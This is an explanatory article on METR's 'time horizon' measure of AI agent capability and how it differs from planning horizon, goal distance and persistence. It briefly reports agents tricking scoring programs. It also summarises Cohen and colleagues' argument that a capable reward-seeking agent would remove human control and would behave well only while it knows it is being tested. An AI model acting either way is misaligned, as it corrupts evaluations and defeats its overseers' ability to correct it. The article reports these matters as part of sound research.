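# Human task completion time as a measure of how far ahead an AI agent plans

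## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon measures the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) agent in human working time. An agent is a language model connected to tools. It runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance. An agent with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, which began work in 2023 as an independent evaluator of AI models. The Indian Express reported in *How do you measure an AI boom?* that Wall Street investors study METR's chart of time horizons against release dates as closely as AI researchers do.

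People disagree about what a time horizon means. Some take a longer time horizon as a sign that the agent has a longer planning horizon, meaning that it represents and compares the consequences of its actions further into the future when it chooses what to do. Others hold that a time horizon measures only how much work the agent gets through before an error ends the attempt. A fair amount of this disagreement depends on how METR makes the measurement.

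Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because models quickly reach the top of any one benchmark, which leaves no single test able to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Human working time covers a wide enough range to compare them, from seconds to years. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with suggesting human time as a yardstick for AI, and cite similar concepts in earlier work by Carlsmith and Cotra.

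### From tasks to a curve

Measuring a time horizon starts with a collection of tasks. METR wants each one to be a self-contained, coherent piece of work, with clear instructions and an outcome that a program can score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its running figures, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

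Next, METR pays skilled people, called baseliners, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. The baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task, its human completion time, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The times are noisy, sometimes very noisy, and a single slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it would raise the ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates instead for 21 tasks.

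The agent then attempts every task several times, because the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran each task eight times, and METR now runs each one six times. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools and manages its use of them. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

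Every run has to count as a success or a failure, and many tasks have only those two outcomes. When a task yields a continuous score, such as the speed of a finished program, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. For most of these tasks, the pass mark is the target score that the baseliners were also trying to reach. For a handful of eight-hour research problems, it is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

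The last step is a curve fit. METR relates the agent's successes and failures to the logarithm of human completion time, fits an S-shaped curve, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has this equation:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human completion time of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The parameters h and β are fitted separately for each agent.

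When t equals h the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, says how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and its role is easier to see after a little rearranging. With natural logarithms, the equation is the same as

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left-hand side is the odds of success. Each doubling of task length divides those odds by 2^β. Take two agents that both have a time horizon of two hours. If the first has a slope of 0.5, the formula predicts success on 67% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 33% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. If the second has a slope of 2, the predictions are 94% and 6%. One would use these two agents quite differently, and the headline figure would not distinguish them. (The same curve also gives a horizon at any other success threshold. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times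 shorter.)

### A worked example

In this example with invented data, an agent attempts each of five tasks eight times. The last column shows the success rates that the fitted curve predicts.

| Human completion time | Successes in 8 runs | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 100% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 6 | 75% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 88% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 38% | 32% |
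| 16 hours | 0 | 0% | 9% |

A fitting program finds the values of h and β that make these 40 results as probable as possible, which are h ≈ 124 minutes and β ≈ 1.13. We can check the four-hour row by hand. The ratio h/t is 124/240, or about 0.52. Raising that to the power 1.13 gives odds of about 0.47, which correspond to a probability of 0.47/1.47, or 32%.

The agent has a time horizon of about two hours, although no task in the set takes two hours. It also did better on the one-hour task than on the 15-minute one, which is normal. The horizon comes from the curve as a whole, and results on individual tasks can differ widely from that curve.

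If the agent had solved the 16-hour task on four of its eight runs instead of none, the same fit would give a time horizon of about seven hours, so changing the results on a single long task would more than triple the estimate. If the agent had succeeded on all 40 runs, the data would set no upper limit on h, because a larger value would always fit a little better. A suite can therefore measure an agent's time horizon only if the agent fails a fair share of the tasks.

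In METR's fit, Kwa and colleagues group closely related tasks into families and weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate the result. A family of nine, for example, counts as three tasks. The formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is roughly true on average. The logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over models, though there is a visible jump between tasks of under a minute and the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without that assumption and found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If that is right, going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though each multiplies the horizon by ten.

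### The task suites

The original suite held 170 tasks from three sources. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these so that the suite could measure models from before 2023. HCAST, a varied collection of software tasks, supplied 97 that take between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of hard research-engineering problems in machine learning, and are each eight hours long.

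Kwa and colleagues give examples of tasks of different lengths. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, with "run.sh" among the options. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics processor code that makes a Python tool for testing trading strategies on past data about 30 times faster, while keeping all its functions intact. Besides taking longer, this last task requires repeatedly trying changes and timing the results, whereas the first requires knowing only one fact.

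In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR wanted more long tasks because, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, and few remained that the best agents failed. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

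The new suite also changed the measured horizons of models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR switched to different evaluation software at the same time, but it attributed most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. These shifts are a reason for caution when comparing models to the nearest ten minutes.

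METR introduced its next suite, TH2, in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the same day, METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take a person much longer than the original ones, while others are more open-ended and call for judgment. Timing enough people on a task that lasts for weeks is slow and expensive, and METR already relied on estimates for most of the long tasks in TH1.1. The human times for the longest tasks in TH2 are therefore probably based more on informed opinion than on direct timing.

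### Task length and running time

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and they need to look up less. An agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, but it would still count as a two-hour task on the curve.

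METR explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act autonomously. It is therefore not the length of time someone can safely leave the agent alone. A ten-line script that checks a website every minute will run for a year without supervision, but nobody would say it has a one-year time horizon. And an agent that reliably takes forty minutes to finish tasks that take people eight hours has shown nothing about how it would behave over a week.

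The mistake is easy to make and common in print. Banyan Hill wrote in its investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, that AI has been doubling "the amount of time it can stay on task" every seven months. Sydney Von Arx, who worked on the original study, told MIT Technology Review that there are "a bunch of ways" people read too much into the graph. The journalist Derek Thompson discusses this remark in his list of myths about the graph.

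According to METR, a 50% time horizon of two hours means something between succeeding on half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each of them. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most tasks near the horizon, chance has little effect on the outcome. Something about the task other than its length determines whether the agent succeeds, and the curve averages over these differences between tasks.

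### The trend and the latest values

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against its release date and found that horizons had doubled every 207 days (roughly seven months) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Lee (2026) lists later values from METR's chart in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The highest value since then is for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter piece from that month, put it at roughly 16 hours.

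| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours | *AI can do the work* |

The estimated doubling time depends on the start date. Using TH1.1, with older estimates for models before 2023, METR got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days from 2023 onwards, and 89 days from 2024 onwards. Newsroom America's description of the plot as doubling "every four months" is close to the 131-day figure. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the new task suite, since the old tasks gave 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. Most of it does not depend on the change of tasks, however, and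 later models have kept up with the faster pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's Ajeya Cotra recalls that the trend up to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that she had raised her own median forecast to 24 hours to allow for a speed-up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of that forecast.

The slope of the trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, the horizons of all models will be too high, but the doubling time will barely change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%.

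Individual estimates near the top of the range are much less certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because, as in the worked example, the agent solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left too few failures to fit the curve precisely. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 are unreliable, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview shows little more than that the model has reached the limit of what the suite can measure.

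*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, reproduces a larger estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd estimates that the strongest available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. He extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal index of model capability, so it is not comparable with the horizons that METR measured by running agents on tasks.

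Even in the well-supported part of the record, the time horizon rose from two seconds to most of a working day or more in seven years. It is less clear which abilities have grown, because the fit uses only how long each task takes a person and whether the agent succeeded, not how the agent did it. Kwa and colleagues attributed the rise to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. They didn't list planning, although "logical reasoning" could include some of it. A long debugging job may require the agent to think several hours of work ahead, or the agent may be able to finish it by taking one sensible step after another and rarely making a mistake. The measured time horizon would be the same in both cases, so a longer one doesn't by itself show that the agent plans further ahead.

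## What "planning horizon" can mean

The claim that AI agents now think further ahead could mean any of four things. An agent may look further into the future when it chooses its next action (its planning horizon), care about outcomes that are further off (its goal distance), stay with one goal for longer before it drops or forgets it (its persistence), or be able to finish longer tasks. A time horizon measures only the last of these.

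One person can have four quite different values. A doctoral student might plan three days of laboratory work at a time, want a degree that is four years off, have stuck with the same project for eighteen months, and be able to finish alone any analysis that takes an expert up to a week. In people these quantities probably tend to go together, since someone who can't hold on to a goal seldom finishes long projects. In a machine, an engineer can set some of them separately. (To "care" about an outcome means here only that the outcome affects which option the agent prefers. It implies nothing about feelings.)

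### How far ahead the agent looks

Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses a dog to illustrate the planning horizon. A dog that comes when called acts for a reward a few seconds away, but it plausibly never acts for one months away. The textbook distinguishes agents that don't consider the future, agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead, agents that look as far as their goal however many steps that takes, and "infinite horizon" planners, which plan to go on forever. Its example of an infinite horizon planner is the module that keeps a legged robot upright. That module must work for as long as the robot runs, but it could do so by looking a second or less ahead, so the example is as much about how long an agent keeps operating as about how far ahead it looks.

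Engineers build receding-horizon controllers, which predict the results of various sequences of N actions, pick the best sequence, carry out only its first action, observe what happened and plan again. With N = 20, a controller that runs for 10,000 steps makes 10,000 plans, each covering only the next 20 steps.

This works badly when an early choice has a consequence just out of range. A robot that looks 20 steps ahead may enter a corridor that turns into a dead end after 30, because every position it can foresee from the entrance looks like progress. Where a problem has no such traps, short plans are enough. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified features of a problem's rewards and dynamics that limit how much an agent loses by looking less far ahead, provided its model of the world is accurate. (An MDP, or Markov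 decision process, is a formal description of a problem: its states, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards.)

An agent can also act with foresight without looking ahead at the moment of choice. Training can produce a policy, a rule that leads straight from a situation to an action, and the rule may reflect consequences that come long after the action. *When to Trust Your Model* describes a system that uses its predictive model to learn such a policy instead of planning afresh at each step. A language model that has learned to write tests before it changes a program may be similar. The tests are useful an hour later, but the model needn't represent that later use when it writes them. This makes it hard to infer a planning horizon from behaviour alone.

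### How much distant outcomes count

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, the usual way to say how much the future matters is a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its full value, and the agent tries to maximise the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If every reward equals 1, the discounted rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon. A discount factor γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps, 0.99 gives 100 and 0.999 gives 1,000.

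Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but everything from step 100 onwards still makes up 37% of the total weight. A reward about 69 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one, so the agent would give up a reward now for one twice as large if the wait were 68 steps or fewer. The duration of a step also depends on the agent. A hundred steps take ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and more than three months for a trading program that acts once a day.

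The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. Suppose the agent gives full weight to every reward, however late, but each step carries a 1% chance that the process ends. The chance of reaching step k is then 0.99^k, so the expected total is the same sum as before. The agent collects 100 rewards on average and has about an even chance of lasting 69 steps. An agent that expects this risk of interruption should therefore make the same choices as one that discounts rewards by 1% per step.

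The half-life model of long tasks applies the same arithmetic to errors. If each step carries a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, an agent will finish 69-step tasks about half the time. The 69 depends only on the error rate, so it would be the same whether the agent looked one step ahead or a thousand. The earlier formula describes how the agent weighs the future rather than how long its attempts last.

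### When a shorter planning horizon works better

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and determines how much later rewards count towards the agent's score. The planning discount factor is a setting of the algorithm that chooses the actions, and it can be lower. In the terms above, the goal distance can be longer than the planning horizon.

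When an agent has estimated its model of the world from limited data, it often does better with a planning horizon shorter than the evaluation horizon, even if computation is not a constraint. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation discount factor to 0.99. For every problem they simulated data sets of between 5 and 50 short random walks and estimated a model from each. They then computed the best policy in that model at eleven different planning discount factors and scored each policy in the true problem. On average, the best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100.

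The proposed explanation is overfitting. If the planner considers only immediate rewards, only one policy can come out best (barring ties), regardless of where the model predicts actions will lead. The further ahead the planner looks, the more policies can come out best, depending on the details of the model. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, it becomes more likely that a policy comes out best because of a mistake in the model, much as a very flexible curve fits the noise in a small sample.

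They also prove a bound. Writing H for the effective planning horizon and H* for the effective evaluation horizon, the loss from planning with an estimated model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

R(H* − H) + 2RH² √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at planning horizon H, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The left term is the loss from planning too short a distance ahead, which vanishes as H approaches H*. The right term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with at least the square of H and shrinks as data accumulate. The bound is much too loose for choosing a value of H, but it explains why an intermediate value tends to be best.

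Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover collects rock samples. The planner had an accurate model this time, but the problem was too large to search completely, so it sampled possible futures from its current position. The researchers tried plans of up to 20 steps. An intermediate length always scored highest, and the best length increased as the number of sampled futures went from 5,000 to 100,000. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, many times longer than any plan the rover made, but making the plans longer could lower its score.

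The right planning horizon can vary within one problem. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets the horizon for each state according to how much error the model accumulates near it, and reports that this speeds up learning.

If something similar holds for agents built on language models, better knowledge of the world would make longer plans worthwhile, and planning horizons might well grow along with time horizons. It would also mean that an agent with imperfect knowledge can do better on a long task by planning less of it in advance. But ten-state problems are very different from software engineering, so I would not use these results to estimate the size of either effect.

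### Three cases that pull the quantities apart

| Case | Planning horizon | Goal distance | Persistence | Human completion time of what it can finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Many moves | End of the game | Five minutes | Five minutes |
| Knitting a jumper from a pattern | A row or two | The finished jumper | Forty hours | Forty hours |
| A clumsy agent with a year-long aim | Unknown | A year | A year | Under ten minutes |

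A chess player who thinks for five minutes may plan much further ahead than that. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, report that cognitive scientists mainly model human planning as search through a decision tree. The player imagines a move, the possible replies and the next moves after those, then compares the resulting positions. If the plan covers ten moves by each side, at five minutes a move, it spans 100 minutes of play, twenty times as long as the player spent thinking. At one move a day, the same plan would span 20 days.

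Lookahead and a long time horizon did go together in chess, too. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reports Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days if tested on chess. The estimate depends on a speculative link between playing strength and human thinking time. Those programs did search ahead, but their lookahead was useful only for chess.

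Knitting takes far longer and needs much less foresight. Each row is knitted into the one before, so forty people couldn't knit a sleeve forty times faster. METR's rule against counting many separate short tasks as one long task therefore wouldn't obviously exclude it. But the designer of the pattern has already done most of the planning. The knitter needs to read the next line, count correctly and notice a dropped stitch before knitting another twenty rows. A machine that did this reliably would have a forty-hour time horizon for knitting but a planning horizon of perhaps a minute.

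In the third case, an agent might be told to make a web shop profitable within a year. It keeps the goal in a file, reads the file every morning, and judges each option by its likely effect on the year's profit. It also breaks the checkout page, misreads invoices, and fails most tasks that would take a person ten minutes. Its time horizon is therefore under ten minutes, even though its goal is a year away, and pursuing the goal more persistently would not change that measurement.

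### Why safety arguments depend on the difference

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn about what they call long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen discussed the definition in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. It covers any algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better "over a long time horizon". The definition concerns goal distance, because the algorithm chooses between plans by their distant outcomes, and it requires a planning horizon long enough to compare those outcomes. It doesn't specify how long the agent persists or what length of task it can finish, so despite the similar wording it is unrelated to METR's measure.

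Cohen and colleagues argue that if a capable system aims to maximise its reward, and people may withhold that reward, the system has a strong reason to remove people's control over it when it gets the opportunity. They extend this argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. They add that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. Cohen explained in the interview that an agent that recognises a test has reason to behave well until the test is over, and that giving it a real opportunity to escape would be reckless. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

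Cohen's design for a safer agent shows why goal distance matters. His "boxed myopic" agent works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only its reward for the current episode, which ends before the door opens. A clever enough agent of this kind might predict how its actions would affect the world afterwards, but it would have no reason to bring those effects about, because they couldn't change its reward. It could have a long planning horizon and a short goal distance. Cohen concedes that the sealed room would make the agent inconvenient for many commercial uses. He also accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even very good, but says nobody yet knows how to build those on purpose.

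The hapless shopkeeper fits the definition but is no threat to anyone. For this reason, the proposal applies only to "sufficiently capable" agents, and Cohen says a law would need proxies for capability alongside the definition. A time horizon could reasonably be one of those proxies, but it couldn't establish that an agent is a long-term planning agent, since an excellent knitter would score just as well. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, would instead base regulation on "autonomous action sequences", which is closer to how long an agent acts on its own than to its goals.

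### Earlier uses of task length

Two earlier quantities helped make "horizon" a common word in AI forecasting, and they measure different things. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a quantity called horizon length to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Horizon length is roughly how much experience a model needs before one can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of experience from the model's point of view. She discussed the report on the podcast AXRP, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

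*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes a passage that describes the estimate as the product of the horizon length, the computation the model uses per subjective second, and a term that depends on its number of parameters. A horizon ten times as long therefore requires ten times the computation. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, whereas one that learned only from whether month-long projects succeeded would have a horizon length of about 2.6 million seconds. Other things being equal, it would need 2.6 million times the computation of a model with a horizon length of one second.

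Cotra's quantity is a property of the training signal and is closest to goal distance. It does not limit the tasks that the finished model can do. For example, GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next word, but it had a time horizon of about four minutes.

Richard Ngo's 2023 proposal in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* is much closer to METR's. He calls a system a t-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects and judging grammar, a one-hour AGI at exams and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a company. This standard is far harder to meet than a time horizon on software tasks because the system must outperform experts across many kinds of task, so an agent with a one-hour time horizon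 in METR's suite may fall far short of a one-hour AGI.

Ngo expects longer tasks to be harder for reasons that concern persistence more than lookahead. He thinks that staying coherent over time is very difficult, and that longer episodes differ more from what a model was trained on. He also predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans in many domains, while the best humans would remain better at pursuing a plan robustly over several days. He thinks writing a plan doesn't help very much, because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and repeat, which is close to receding-horizon control.

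He treats a one-year AGI as able to do almost everything, because he thinks people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts that don't need the full context. Ho points out a problem with taking this idea too far. In principle, one could split the whole economy into one-second tasks, but the tasks would depend heavily on context, and it would be hard to tell which of them had caused a success or failure. Someone also has to choose the parts so that they fit together later. If a person does that, the agent can complete its share with very little planning of its own.

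*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether task length measures a single trait. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. A reply below the essay defends the measure as an empirical trend, which can be useful for prediction without a theory to explain it. That seems right, but being useful for prediction doesn't show that a time horizon measures how far ahead a mind looks.

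### How long agents run in practice

Running time is another quantity, which companies can measure directly from their logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat.

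The rise was smooth across model releases. Greater ability alone would probably have caused a jump with each new model, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

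Anthropic compares its figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. It also warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The warning deserves more weight than the comparison, because a model working at seven times human speed would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes. For the longest turns, speed alone could therefore explain the whole gap.

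A week-long project can also consist almost entirely of one-minute turns, so a short turn does not imply a short-lived goal. Claude Code's most common reason for stopping is to offer the user a choice between approaches, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

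## What human completion time records

A task's human completion time covers everything a baseliner does between starting the task and finishing it successfully. Planning takes up only part of that time. Baseliners also read the instructions and existing files, look things up, type, wait for programs to run, and try things that don't work. METR's curve uses only the total, so two tasks with the same total count as equally long even if people spend the time differently.

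### Where the minutes go

The table below breaks down two invented one-hour tasks. In the first, a programmer gets an old program running on a new computer. The computer reports a missing component, the programmer installs it, and the computer reports another. In the second, a programmer has to find an order for moving a company's twelve databases to new machines, one at a time, without ever cutting off a database that others still need.

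| Minutes spent on | Reviving the old program | Ordering the database moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading instructions and files | 12 | 9 |
| Looking things up | 13 | 3 |
| Typing | 6 | 4 |
| Waiting for programs | 17 | 2 |
| Trying things that fail | 9 | 6 |
| Deciding what to do next | 3 | 36 |

Deciding what to do next takes up 5% of the first hour-long task and 60% of the second. Not all of that time is spent looking ahead, since choosing which error message to deal with first is also a decision. An agent that succeeded at both tasks would get the same credit for each. If most tasks in a suite were like the first, agents could reach longer time horizons on it without looking any further ahead.

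*The latest AI scaling graph*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, describes a METR task that involves writing software to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies. The task's specification is 3,000 words long, and its average human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes. Reading the specification once at 250 words a minute takes 12 minutes, which is under 1% of the total. The task's summary mentions many edge cases and tricky details. A programmer could probably work through many of these one at a time, so almost 24 hours of work need not require planning 24 hours ahead.

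Human completion time in research can consist mostly of failed attempts. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, most of the time went into ideas that did not work. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human effort. Someone who could tell in advance which ideas would fail would need far fewer hours, so a long completion time in this kind of work partly reflects how little people could foresee. An agent could match the contributors by foreseeing more or by trying bad ideas faster.

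### When a long task counts as one task

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore still count as a one-hour task. METR treats a search for a few facts in ten million words the same way, because many people could each search a part. Writing for METR nine months after the original study was published, one of its main authors accordingly described a time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

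This rule favours tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, but such tasks may not require planning, because dependence between steps is different from lookahead. Dependence means that the right action at step 50 varies with the results of steps 1 to 49, and an agent may only need to remember those results to cope with it. Lookahead means that the agent, at step 50, compares its options by their likely effects at step 51 and beyond.

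A treasure hunt with 96 clues, each giving the location of the next, would take eight hours at five minutes a clue. Extra people would not shorten it, because nobody knows where the sixtieth clue is until someone has found the fifty-ninth. Yet the hunter never has to plan beyond the next clue.

Now suppose that the hunter gets all 96 locations at the start and has to drive to them all on a single tank of fuel. If this also takes eight hours, METR's rule would allow both hunts as eight-hour tasks. But in the second hunt, a driver who always heads for the nearest location may run out of fuel before reaching them all, so it helps to compare whole routes before setting off.

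METR's example of a long task, debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault, is closer to the first hunt. The programmer needs to remember past attempts well but could hardly have planned for a fault that was still hidden. Planning ahead matters more when early choices use up a scarce resource or are hard to undo. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that few of its tasks have either feature, so most of METR's tasks are probably more like following clues than planning a route.

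The rule also excludes only trivial splits. A program might have five separate parts that each take an hour to write, plus a final hour to join them together. Five people could finish it in two hours, but a baseliner working alone would take six.

### Newcomers and insiders

METR times people who are new to the project. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they lack the background knowledge people build up in a job. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. It warns that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job, where they already know the code and can draw on earlier conversations.

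Kwa and colleagues measured this gap on METR's own repositories, which hold the code its staff maintain. For a small set of internal pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), they compared how long contractors and the repositories' maintainers needed to resolve the same issues. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At that ratio, a repair that takes a maintainer 10 minutes would take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours. AI agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. This makes sense, because agents, like contractors, start out unfamiliar with the project.

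The contractor presumably spends most of the extra time learning where things are and how they fit together. The repair is the same and probably requires no more lookahead from a contractor than from a maintainer. A task's length can therefore change by a factor of 18 with little change in the planning it requires.

The gap also affects forecasts. If horizons double every 207 days, a factor of 5 corresponds to about 16 months of progress and a factor of 18 to about 28 months. Someone who assumes that an agent with a two-hour horizon can replace two hours of a maintainer's work could therefore be about 16 to 28 months too early.

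The choice of reference person can also affect the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to large open-source programs. Its annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the annotators' estimates fall further short of contractors' times on easier tasks.

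Suppose the best model progresses in one year from repairs that take contractors one hour to repairs that take them eight hours. That is three doublings, or one every 122 days. If the annotators rate the same repairs at five minutes and four hours, the same progress is 5.6 doublings, or one every 65 days.

Baseliners can also be faster because they use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a different machine-learning benchmark, notes that METR's baseliners could use language models on the eight-hour research problems. WeirdML's reference person is a median AI researcher working without AI. Help from a language model shortens a task's recorded time, which lowers the horizon of every model tested on it, even though the models are no worse.

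### Noise and failed attempts

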